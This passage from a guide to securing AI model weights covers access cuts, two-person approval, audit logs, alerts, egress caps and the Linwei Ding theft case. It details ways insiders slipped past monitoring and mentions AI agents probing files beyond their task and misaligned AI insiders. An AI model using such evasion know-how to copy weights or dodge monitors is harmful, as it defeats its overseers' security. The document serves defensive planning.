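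Larger studies have found similar behavior. For *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (2017), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that frustration with burdensome security builds up and discourages people from following even the easy rules. In their interviews, 13 people described employees using colleagues' accounts because official access took too long. One said a new team member waited about four months for access and got it when he was about to leave. Twelve people kept local copies of files they were working on because of problems with the remote connection.

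When a rule makes official access too slow, researchers may share accounts or keep local copies of the weights. Both workarounds would be serious at an AI company, because shared accounts cause the access log to record the wrong person and local copies put the weights on laptops. Other security measures are supposed to solve these problems.

Nineteen of the people interviewed also said they had behaved securely because it took little effort or came along with some other change. One gave the example of a new office without assigned desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight. Nineteen complained that the company did not manage access properly, and one of them knew of five or six people who had left or moved on and still had a password. Employees like these might well welcome a cleanup of old permissions. But the participants had volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so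 they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did.

A rule that costs nothing to introduce can still try employees' patience. RAND's SL1 list includes locking screens after a short period of inactivity, such as 60 seconds. Sasse lists "mouse-jigglers and dipping birds" among the devices people use to defeat screen locks. A five-minute lock is less strict, but it might protect more computers if people leave it on.

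The ten share the compliance budget with everyone else who makes rules, including the legal department and the people who manage laptops. They can sometimes make room for a useful measure by dropping a less useful one. RAND's examples of password rules at SL2 include changing passwords every several months, and Sasse gives two hours a month spent updating passwords as one example of the burden on users. If the login team drops the regular changes when it introduces hardware keys, researchers get back some time to make up for the extra tap.

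## Reducing the number of people who can reach the weights

Removing permissions that people no longer use takes very little out of anyone's compliance budget, because most of them never notice the loss. This makes it a good first step in reducing the number of people at the invented company who can reach the weights, which is now 311. Later cuts will affect people who use their access, so the ten will have to offer them something in return, such as quick approvals or a tool that lets them work without being able to copy the files.

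### Why the number matters

Anyone with access might steal the weights, and an outsider might take over any of their accounts. An attacker who relies on deception needs only one person to make a mistake. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk, Jeffrey of the nonprofit Palisade Research described how the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 purely by deceiving people. The group stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords.

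Suppose that each of n people independently has the same chance p of stealing the weights or losing control of their account in a given year. The chance that this happens to nobody is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft or lost account is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses an illustrative p of 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

| People with access | Chance of at least one event in a year |
|---|---|
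| 1,000 | 39% |
| 311 | 14% |
| 110 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1% |

Google engineers have used the same arithmetic to argue for limits on who can change the company's live systems. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, assume that 14 people look after each service and that each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage. The chance of at least one major outage is then under 1.4% for one team, but over 75% for the 1,400 people who look after 100 services.

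In practice, the risks are correlated. One flaw in the software that manages everyone's laptops could expose dozens of accounts on the same day, and a round of layoffs could give many people a grievance at once. If p stays the same, this clustering makes a year with at least one event less likely than the formula predicts, but more accounts are likely to be compromised in such a year. In the extreme case where all 1,000 accounts could only be compromised together, the yearly chance would be 0.05% instead of 39%.

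Attackers also choose their targets. If 950 people lose access, a determined attacker will concentrate on the remaining 50, and the chance that the weights are stolen through any one of them will rise. That chance was probably already higher for these 50 than for the others, because they work with the weights every day and a copy made by one of them looks like ordinary work.

If 950 occasional users each have a 0.01% yearly chance of an event and 50 regular users each have a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one event in a year is 29%. Removing all 950 occasional users lowers it only to 22%. Then halving the chance for each of the 50 regular users lowers it to 12%. The ten should still remove the occasional users if they can do so with little effort, but the 50 regular users need most of the protection.

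Hardware security keys can lower the chance for each of the 50. Google (2019) describes a year-long study with two universities of how well basic precautions prevent account takeovers. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, evaluated 14 kinds of extra login check against more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Adding a recovery phone number blocked up to 66% of the targeted attacks. According to HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers*, codes sent by text message blocked 76% of them, prompts on the user's device blocked 90%, and security keys blocked all of them.

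The study covered Google accounts in general, so although keys stopped every attack it recorded, they might not stop a state's best hackers. If account takeovers make up half of the 0.5% chance in the example and keys stop nearly all of them, the total for the 50 people falls to about 12%, and that remaining risk comes from the people themselves.

### Four cuts and an emergency route

**The storage team should remove permissions that have gone unused for 90 days.** RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for removing unnecessary permissions "frequently" but doesn't specify an interval. Ninety days should be longer than most breaks between projects. The team lists each permission with the date its holder last used it, emails the holders, waits two weeks and removes any permission nobody has justified keeping.

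This will break tasks that people do less than once a quarter, such as a yearly audit or a backup test. Someone returning from parental leave will also have lost access. Automated accounts are riskier to remove because they can't answer the email, so somebody has to check them by hand. To make the change easy to reverse, the team saves the old list and restores access on request for the next 30 days without asking for a new justification.

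Recent use is only a rough guide to need, since people may open files out of habit. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, guidance from the New Zealand government, recommends comparing each person's permissions with what their job requires. It also recommends giving administrators a separate account for administrative work, so that an attacker who takes over their everyday account gains less access. Separate accounts would suit the invented company's 18 cloud and account administrators.

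Suppose 38 of the 40 people who kept access through the old project group lose it. The number who can read the weight files falls from 110 to 72. But if 25 of the 38 also run jobs under the shared account, they can still reach the weights that way, so the total number of people who can reach the weights falls only from 311 to 298. The ten should therefore recount after every change instead of subtracting the number of permissions removed.

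Many companies automatically add each new researcher to a broad group. If that group can read the weights, every new researcher gets access without anyone deciding to grant it. The storage team can remove that group's access, create a separate group for the weights, and add people by name. The cluster team can also replace the shared service account with one account per project, and give access to the weights only to projects whose jobs load them.

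Any jobs that the new access rule breaks will be ones people have forgotten, such as a nightly evaluation or a script that new employees copy from each other. It helps to run the rule in report-only mode for two weeks, during which the system allows every request but records those it would have refused. Teams can then fix the affected jobs and enforce the rule on one cluster before the others. They can reverse the change by restoring the old group's permission, provided nobody has deleted the group.

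A researcher whose job fails with "access denied" also needs to know whom to ask. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide to giving people only the permissions they need, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues suggest that the error message include a reference code the support team can look up. More trusted users could also be shown which group to join. The guide warns against explaining too much, because an attacker could work out the access rules from the explanation.

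At the invented company, 175 people can now reach the weights only through the shared account. If 130 of them turn out not to need the weights, removing their access reduces the total number of people who can reach them to 168.

**Replacing standing access with time-limited access.** Standing access stays in force whether or not anyone is using it, while time-limited access starts when a person requests it for a stated purpose and expires automatically. Barrett and colleagues describe granting time-limited access either on a schedule, such as for the length of an engineer's on-call shift, or on demand. They recommend tying requests to something software can check, such as the number of an open support ticket, because a free-text reason is hard to verify automatically. RAND says nobody should have persistent access at SL3.

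The worst disruption that expiring access can cause is cutting off a long training run halfway through. The run's service account should therefore keep access until the run ends, while people's personal access expires. Researchers will also need access when no approver is awake, so the storage team can agree in advance on a list of people who get access as soon as they enter a reason. If expiry still causes trouble, the team can extend the access periods or give one group its standing access back.

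Granting access quickly matters because the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed borrowed accounts when official access took too long. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) reported that their team at Google worked without giving anyone standing permission to change live systems alone. The team made half as many manual changes in the year it began enforcing its policy as in the year before. The speakers credited the policy for the drop, but they were reporting on their own team's work.

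Time limits on access mainly hinder outsiders. If 137 people may request access but only 15 have it on a given day, an outsider who takes over one of the 137 accounts will usually have to make a request, which leaves a record. An insider can make the same request without arousing suspicion. The storage team can also use the records to see who never requests access, and take those people off the list after another 90 days.

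**Bulk reads should require two-person approval.** Anyone who wants to read a large part of the weights would then need a second authorized person to agree. The threshold for approval should apply to total reads over time, since otherwise a thief could take the file in small pieces. With a threshold of 10 gigabytes in any 30 days, somebody staying just below it would need more than a year to collect 125 gigabytes, a quarter of the compressed model in the earlier example.

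The team can have a second person review the code of each standard job once, and require approval for each read only when a person copies files directly or runs code that nobody has reviewed. Requiring approval for every read would be unworkable, because servers and research jobs load the whole model all the time. RAND adds that two-person approval of security-related code must have no bypass, such as an option to force a change through or another route to the same files.

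The second person also needs to know what they are agreeing to. Barrett and colleagues note that approvers can be much more confident about a narrow request than about broad access. On Beekley and Bird's team, each approval covers one specific command or change and can be used only once. Beekley said the process "takes a minute."

A harder problem is that the second person may be afraid to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who gets a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting the engineer report it to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent check a share of the approvals. They conclude that the system has little value if people can't say no. At a company with indifferent leaders, the ten should probably ask the storage team's manager to promise in writing to support anyone who refuses.

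Two-person control can take little staff time if the second person only has to approve each bulk read. If the invented company has 20 bulk reads a week and each approval takes two minutes, the second person spends 40 minutes a week on approvals. Schneier wrote in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs, which seems plausible when two people have to be present for the whole job.

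Under the same illustrative assumptions as in the table, a theft that needs any one of 50 people has a 2.5% yearly chance, and one that needs any two of them has a chance of about 0.03%. The lower figure depends heavily on each person's risk being independent of the others'. Barrett and colleagues warn that if everyone uses the same centrally managed workstations, an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several. For very risky actions, they suggest that the person making the request also confirm it on a secured phone. This check doesn't stop an insider from making the request, because the insider has the phone.

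Sometimes requiring approval will delay an urgent repair, or a request will come when only one person on the team is working. If this happens often, the storage team can temporarily switch to notification, which lets the read go ahead and immediately sends a second person a message about it.

A company should have a logged way to bypass these controls when they fail, and should set it up before it starts enforcing approvals. Czapiński and Wolafka describe several fallbacks. If the approval service is down, engineers first contact the people who run it, and can then ask to act alone with a written justification, which should alert the security team. If the software that passes on their commands has failed, they can ask for temporary membership of the old groups.

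Barrett and colleagues recommend monitoring every use of the emergency route, testing it regularly, and limiting it to the few engineers who keep the service running. Beekley and Bird's team practices using it, and after it is used, someone from another team asks whether there was a good reason. The main danger is that people start using it because it is convenient. Barrett and colleagues see repeated use for the same task as a sign that the ordinary tools need a safer way to do it, and suggest that the team review recent uses at its weekly meeting.

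These controls can also prevent accidents. Google's Zero Touch Prod project requires every change to its live systems to come from automation, pass a software check first or go through an audited emergency route. Google estimates that this could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated, based on classifying a sample of incident reports and extrapolating to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka describe the figure as a share of the outages "in scope", which may not include all outages, and say that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system.

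The 13% figure covers mistakes, such as a typing error that shuts down the wrong cluster, so it can't be used to estimate how many thefts the controls would prevent. But it could help the ten persuade a cluster team that worries more about a ruined training run than about spies.

### The NSA's missing baseline

The US National Security Agency tried to reduce access with its director's full support but had trouble showing that it had succeeded. In 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden disclosed classified agency documents. That August the director, Keith Alexander, announced a plan to cut about 90% of the agency's system administrators and automate much of their work, as reported in The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013).

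The NSA also introduced a rule that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, which Alexander said would take time.

In 2016 the US Department of Defense's Inspector General audited seven of the 40 measures that the NSA had adopted after the breach. The audit found that the agency had effectively implemented two, partly implemented two more, and not effectively implemented the other three. One of those three was reducing the number of "privileged users", people such as system administrators who have more access than ordinary work requires.

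The NSA could not show how many privileged users it had started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to track them. In the summer of 2013, it took privileged access away from a large group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. The auditors said the agency should have used the resulting count as a starting point for cuts, but it reported the count as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

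Much the same happened with the staff who were allowed to move data on removable media. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the breach. When the agency made everyone reapply, it received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of their number. It declared the reduction complete, but the number of approved staff rose over the following year.

The published audit blacks out the user counts, so readers can't tell how close the agency came to its 90% target for system administrators. The auditors credited the agency with dividing administrators into tiers and removing privileged access from some people who didn't need it. The agency responded that it was very proud of its security improvements and that its mission requirements changed daily.

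The ten can avoid the NSA's problem with almost no effort by saving a dated copy of the access list before they remove anyone. They should also recount the people on the list every month. Making everyone reapply is a reasonable way to find out who wants access, but the number of people with access will rise again unless those who approve requests apply the same standard each time. The auditors also recommended consistent procedures for this.

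### Using the weights without copying them

After the first two cuts, 72 people at the invented company can still read the weight files, and another 65 can run code next to the files. Most of these people presumably need the model for their work but may not need the files themselves. RAND's SL3 benchmark would limit even authorized users to copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, and it describes three kinds.

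The most restrictive kind offers a few functions that the security team has reviewed. An employee who wants answers from the model sends it text and receives text. Researchers who want to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, can send in the numerical form of some text and receive the results from the model's last layer. They then send back gradients, which are numbers that indicate how those results should change, and receive the matching gradients for the input. The weights stay on the server.

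Reviewing these functions takes some skill, because a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but anyone can run it repeatedly until they have every weight. RAND also warns against letting users choose a loss function (the formula that scores the model's output during training), run the model with it, and see the result, because an engineer could easily extract the weights this way.

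Some researchers need to run arbitrary code, for example to study what happens inside the model. For them, RAND suggests a secure environment that accepts any code and data but limits how much data can leave. RAND's example limits are 400 kilobytes an hour for a server, or 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a fixed number of accounts, such as 50.

The 2-terabyte model from the earlier example is 500 gigabytes when compressed. A researcher who used their whole quota for theft would need almost 42 years to take the compressed version, or more than ten years to take a quarter of it. Fifty researchers working together, or an outsider who controlled all their accounts, could take a quarter of it in two and a half months.

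Together, the 50 quotas would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the full model. In RAND's example, the total output of such an environment is less than 1% of the model's size per year, so a developer with a model this small would need much lower quotas. RAND also recommends a large safety margin because thieves may find more efficient ways to copy a useful model.

RAND's most flexible option is an isolated network, where engineers can use the weights however they like. The computers have no outside connections, their USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled, and guards or other security measures keep people from carrying electronic devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for work that the other interfaces can't support, but notes that it costs more and is harder to expand.

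Building all this would take many months, and the ten will not get an isolated room without a budget. They could start with the people who only want the model's output, which most AI developers already provide through an internal service. If 40 of the 65 people who run code next to the weights can use that service instead, they can give up their access and still do all their work. Their experiments may also become easier, because they will no longer have to load the model themselves.

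For the remaining tasks, adding a proxy may take less work than building a new tool. A proxy is a program that stands between users and a system, checks each request and passes on those it allows. Google uses what it calls safe proxies to log commands, limit how quickly changes take effect and require a second person's approval. Google found that the proxies can add these controls without substantial changes to the systems behind them. A proxy for model weights could allow a fixed set of evaluations and refuse all other requests.

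Google also lists disadvantages of proxies. They cost money to maintain, and a proxy that fails can cut everyone off, so Google runs several copies. An attacker might try to take one over, although Google's proxies act with the permissions of the person making the request and have no high privileges of their own. Engineers used to connecting directly may resist the change. The storage team can keep the direct route open for named researchers until the proxy supports their work, and restore it for others if their experiments stop working.

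### How low the number should go

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's own benchmark is a compromise that sets different limits for different types of access. The strictest limit, 20 people, applies to making copies of the weights.

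In the illustrative calculation, going from 100 people to 20 lowers the yearly chance from about 5% to 1%. Whether that is worth the disruption depends on the true value of p, which neither side can know precisely. The argument for limiting access to the low tens is stronger against a state that can bribe or threaten anyone it chooses, because every extra person gives the state another possible target. But limiting access to so few people also leaves fewer to approve each other's requests and to repair the system at night.

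RAND thinks that copy-resistant interfaces can greatly reduce this conflict between security and productivity, which seems right. Once 100 researchers can study a model without being able to copy it, the company can strictly limit who can copy it without stopping their work. The experts who want access limited to the low tens of people could apply that limit to those who can read the files, and the other experts could keep their researchers productive.

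The ten can't impose a limit of 20 on the whole company, but a storage team might agree to one for copies of the newest model, because fewer people are used to handling them. The ten should be careful about extending the limits to other material. Schneier considers limiting the number of trusted people the best defense against leaks, but points out that giving employees only the information they need can hamper an organization whose needs keep changing.

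Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about source code. Engineers with broad access can learn from the code and fix problems outside their own jobs, and they are more likely to notice if a colleague writes something inappropriate. Some of a developer's code contains valuable algorithmic insights and may need its own limits, but the ten will meet less resistance if their first proposals cover only the weight files.

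## Logging access and noticing misuse

After the storage team's first cuts to access, 137 people at the invented company can still read the weight files or run code next to them. Nearly everything they do is legitimate, and a thief among them could use the same commands as everyone else. To detect misuse, the company needs an audit log, a record of who did what to which system and when, stored where the people it covers cannot alter it. It also needs alerts, messages that software sends when a logged event matches a rule.

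The log mainly helps after a theft. Investigators can use it to work out which version of the model was stolen, whose account the thief used, and whether the same account had tried before. An alert can stop a theft, but only if somebody reads it and acts before the copying finishes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 2-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to copy, and a quarter of the compressed version takes 17 minutes. A cap on outgoing data would allow more time. Without one, an alert sent on Friday night and not opened until Monday can only help the investigation.

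### What to record and where to keep it

Four kinds of event matter most for weights:

- **Reads of weight files**, with the account, the file, the amount of data, the machine and the time.
- **Permission changes**, including who joined which group, who approved it, and any use of emergency accounts.
- **Large transfers**, with the destination, whether inside or outside the company.
- **New copies**, meaning any new folder above the 100-gigabyte threshold that the team used for its inventory.

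The log should name people as well as accounts. If a researcher's job runs under a project account, the storage system records only that the project read the file, so the cluster team has to add the name of whoever submitted the job. Training jobs and AI agents need their own entries. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should continuously monitor AI models with privileged access, as they do human staff.

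Storage administrators can usually delete anything on the storage system, so it is a bad place to keep a log of what they do. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate administrator access and denied others control over parts of the city's network. Someone with that much control over a system could also erase the record of their misuse.

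The storage system should therefore send each event within seconds to a separate account owned by the security team. Many cloud storage services have a setting that blocks edits and deletions until a chosen date. With this setting on, storage administrators can add to the log but not change it. The security team can read the log but has no access to the weights. An administrator could still switch off logging on the storage system. The log should record that change, and an alert should go out if a system that normally reports every few minutes stops sending events.

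Two years is a sensible minimum for keeping the log. In the theft at Google described below, about 19 months passed between the engineer's first upload and the day the company discovered it, so a one-year log would have lost the earliest uploads. At a million events a day and an assumed 500 bytes per event, two years of logs would take up 365 gigabytes and cost only about $7 a month to store at the earlier assumed price of $20 per terabyte.

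### Three cheap alerts

A useful place to start is an alert for **a bulk read by someone who has never made one**. It could use the same threshold as two-person approval, 10 gigabytes in any 30 days, and go off the first time an account passes it. The alert needs about 90 days of earlier logs to compare against, because without them every account's first bulk read after the team turns it on would look new. It is good at catching an outsider who has taken over an occasional user's account. It won't catch regular users, whose bulk reads are normal and who are best placed to steal the weights, so for them the company has to rely more on two-person approval.

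The storage team's inventory lists where copies should be, so a program can check every new large folder against it and send an alert for **a copy in an unapproved place**. Most of these alerts will come from researchers who made a copy for convenience. The team can then delete the copy or add it to the inventory, which also keeps the inventory up to date. A thief could avoid the alert by splitting the model into folders smaller than 100 gigabytes, or by sending it directly to an outside server, which only the network records would show.

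The remaining alert is for **any access to a decoy file**, a file nobody has reason to open. The storage team could create a folder that looks like a backup of the newest model and fill it with random numbers. A full-size decoy of 2 terabytes would cost $40 a month to store. Backup programs and search tools open every file they find, so the team has to exempt them to avoid false alerts every night. Employees should know that decoys exist, but only two or three people need to know where they are.

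The experts who doubt that decoys work are probably right about insiders who know the storage system, because a researcher who loads the real model every week has no need to explore. But an outsider with a stolen password has to look around, and so does an AI agent searching for files outside its task.

### Ten false alerts a day

Monitoring everything and alerting on anything unusual can produce many false alerts, even if the alert rule is rarely wrong. Suppose a company records a million events a day and its rule wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 harmless events. That rule would still produce ten false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year.

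If a rule raises ten false alerts a day and the company has one real theft every five years, staff will go through 18,250 false alerts for each real one, even if the rule never misses a theft. At 15 minutes each, checking the alerts takes two and a half hours a day. After a few months without a real case, whoever reads them will probably start closing them after a glance, and might close the real one too.

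Checking fewer events is easier than making the rule more accurate, and even a tenfold improvement in accuracy would leave 1,825 false alerts for every theft. The table uses the 20 bulk reads a week from the earlier example, and its other figures are guesses.

| Rule | Events it checks | Share wrongly flagged | False alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything unusual | 1,000,000 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 3,650 |
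| First bulk read by an account | 20 a week | 1 in 20 | 52 |
| Large copy in an unapproved place | 200 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 73 |
| Touch of a decoy file | About 4 a year | All of them | 4 |

Each narrow rule is much less accurate than the broad one. The bulk-read rule, for example, wrongly flags one harmless read in 20. But the narrow rules check so few events that together they produce only 129 false alerts a year, or about five every two weeks. Reading them takes about 32 hours a year instead of more than 900. With one theft every five years, there would still be 645 false alerts for each real one, but a person can give each of them proper attention.

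Narrow rules also miss more, including a thief who stays below every threshold or takes something other than weights. The company should therefore keep its alerts narrow but log a broad range of activity, so that investigators can still search for events that no rule covered.

At least two people should receive every alert, since one of them may be the person it concerns. A good pair would be someone from the security team and someone from the storage team who knows what ordinary work looks like. A few of the ten could offer to take turns if the security team agrees. Whoever closes an alert should first check the account holder's explanation against another source, such as a project plan or the manager who assigned the work.

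Most alerts will come from mistakes, so the first message to the account holder should be a question rather than an accusation. Mistakes still count as insider risk under the usual definitions. Pistillo and colleagues cite several that cover unintentional harm, including one from the CERT Insider Threat Center, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University.

The ten cannot provide staff at night. They could instead ask the storage team to let the system pause an account's access to the weights when it touches a decoy or makes its first bulk read, until someone checks the alert. Researchers might accept this with roughly one false alarm a week from those two rules, but the experiment would end within a week if the system paused ten innocent people's accounts every day.

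### Linwei Ding's uploads at Google

Google had far more security staff and equipment than the ten could get, yet it failed to notice an engineer's uploads for more than a year and a half. Linwei Ding joined in 2019 and worked on software for the chips in Google's AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

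The files described how Google trains and runs large AI models: the design of its own AI chips, its systems for using other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported that the files totaled more than 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 in the first three months.

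During the same period, Ding was pursuing other work in China without telling Google. A Beijing startup offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai.

**What Google's controls missed.** Google restricted the documents to employees whose jobs related to them, which included Ding. Its data-loss prevention system, which monitors files leaving the network, failed to flag his uploads. Ding had copied text and images from Google's documents into the Notes app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed information the monitoring software relied on, such as the author's identifier and the folder the document came from.

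The amount of data made misuse harder to notice. According to testimony reported by The Wire China, Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, and another system records about three trillion data points. At a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 events, the first system would produce 60 false alarms a day.

Google's security team was also supposed to get an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. In December 2023, Ding was in China and had an intern scan his badge at the office on three days. Google did not notice that his laptop and badge were on different continents. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring them to come to the office.

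On about 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a different personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about other employees, so the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator spoke to him by video on 8 December, when it was one in the morning in China. The investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office.

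Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google already had a record of the earlier uploads but did not find it until three weeks later. In the meantime, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning on 26 December.

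**How the theft surfaced.** Around 29 December 2023, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup. Google suspended his network access within about an hour. The next morning he deleted thousands of PDF files from his company laptop, and half an hour later Google locked the laptop remotely. Investigators could still find his uploads in his logged activity. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

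Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". That seems harsh for the first year, when an authorized employee was taking small documents in a form the software could not recognize, but it is easier to defend for 8 December. When an alert leads to a real upload, whoever handles it should search the same person's activity for at least the past year before closing the case. This might take an hour at a small company.

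The extent of the theft took a long time to establish. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed four counts of trade-secret theft and more than 500 files. By February 2025 prosecutors had raised this to more than 1,000 files, with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so.

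Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that the files were personal notes, that they were less valuable than Google said, and that nothing connected them to his company. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but upheld the seven for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing,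 and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

None of the three alerts would have caught Ding. Even at one megabyte per page, a high estimate, the 14,000 pages he took come to 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of the 2-terabyte model. His method of pasting text into a notes app would not work for a model's weights. The alerts work better for weights because a useful copy is so large. A company that also wants to protect documents has to monitor laptops and personal accounts, which produces more false alarms and intrudes much more on employees.

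The case also suggests that people may notice what software misses. The tip came from outside, and an intern knew about the badge, though Ding had not told her he was in China to raise money. In many of the exfiltration cases in the Department of Defense report, people had also noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. The company should therefore give outsiders as well as employees a way to report concerns.

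### When the person in the log is a whistleblower

Some employees will dislike any monitoring because it treats them as suspects. A more serious objection is that the company could use the logs against people who report wrongdoing. A system that detects unauthorized copying can't distinguish good reasons for it from bad ones. Pistillo and colleagues' examples of insiders include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who shared counterintelligence with a foreign state, but also Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, whom many people regard as whistleblowers.

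The ten have a personal reason to take this seriously. They worry about dangers that their company's leaders care little about, so they are among the employees most likely to go to a regulator one day. If they help build a system that records everything their colleagues do, the company could use it first against one of them.

The best protection is to **log systems, not people's messages**. The four kinds of event in the log concern weight files, permissions and very large transfers, not the contents of emails, chats or web searches. An employee who wants to tell a regulator that the company skipped a safety test may need a few documents but not several hundred gigabytes of weights, so the log would show almost nothing about that employee. It would also show almost nothing about someone who took documents as Ding did, but a team that aims to protect weights should accept that limitation.

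The company should also **publish the rules**. One page can explain what the system records, how long it keeps the records, who can search them and for what purpose. The rules should forbid using the logs to measure performance or attendance, or to find out who reported a concern. Employees who know the rules are less likely to suspect something worse. Using security records for other purposes can also make them less reliable. At Google, once an attendance rule gave employees a reason to scan each other's badges, badge records became weaker evidence of where anyone was.

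Finally, the security team should **restrict who can search the logs**. People who handle alerts need to see the event that caused the alert and, if the alert looks real, the earlier activity of the person who triggered it. Any other search should require a written reason and the approval of a second person, preferably from outside the security team, and the system should record it. The team could publish the number of searches every three months without naming anyone. It should delete entries when the two-year retention period ends, unless investigators still need them. The legal department should check the plan first, because laws on monitoring employees differ between countries.

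An executive who wants to find a whistleblower can override all of this, and the ten cannot prevent it. But the company's email and chat servers already hold far more about who has been talking to whom than a log of weight files would. The ten should be much more reluctant to help if someone later proposes adding messages to the log. Logging messages would do little to protect the weights, and they can refuse to work on it without giving up any of the three alerts.

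## Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. It can make copying a model take days or weeks instead of a few hours, which gives someone time to act on an alert. In February 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher behind Plans A to E, proposed that AI developers use one to protect their weights. Weights are so large that a company might be able to let its ordinary data out and still make stealing a model very slow. A cap would be useless for most other secrets, such as passwords, because they are so small.

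Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, gives the example of a machine whose only outgoing wire carries 100 gigabytes a day. An outsider with a stolen password, an employee or an AI agent would need 20 days to send out a 2-terabyte model, even with full control of the machine. A cap like this is also simple to check. Rinberg thinks it should take fewer than 200 lines of code, while access rules depend on many large programs all working properly.

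The company can't set the cap below the amount of data it has to send out, and selling access to a language model means sending out a lot of text.

### How many days a cap buys

Four quantities determine how long a thief who uses the whole cap would need:

**days to steal = weight size ÷ (daily legitimate traffic × compression ratio × safety margin)**

The compression ratio is the compressed size of the outgoing text divided by its original size. The safety margin is how far the cap is set above normal traffic, so that a busy day doesn't cut customers off.

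Rinberg's example has 1 terabyte of weights and 1 terabyte of outgoing text a day. Unlike Rinberg's figures, the table includes a margin of two.

| How the text leaves | Compression ratio | Days to steal, no margin | Days to steal, margin of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compressed with a general small model | 0.18 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Compressed with a small model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 11 | 5.6 |

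Rinberg rounds the middle column to one, five and ten days. Doubling the cap halves all three, which brings the best case in the table to less than a week.

The terabyte of daily text is a rough guess about OpenAI, and it contains an error. Rinberg starts from about 1 trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and allows 2 bytes per token. That comes to 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes in the post. Rinberg also guesses that half of those tokens are output and that OpenAI produces about four times as much as OpenRouter. Correcting the error raises the estimate to 4 terabytes a day.

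A commenter on the post made a separate estimate from the quadrillion tokens that Google processed in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, spread over ten data centers, each center sent out about 700 gigabytes a day, and traffic had probably grown a lot since. The commenter estimated that each data center sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. Rinberg largely agreed.

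Those ranges matter more than any improvement in compression. With a ratio of 0.09 and a margin of two, stealing a 10-terabyte model from a data center that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take 56 days, while stealing a 1-terabyte model from one that sends out 10 terabytes a day would take 13 hours. Counting each data center separately also assumes that the thief controls only one, but someone who controls ten can take a different tenth of the model from each.

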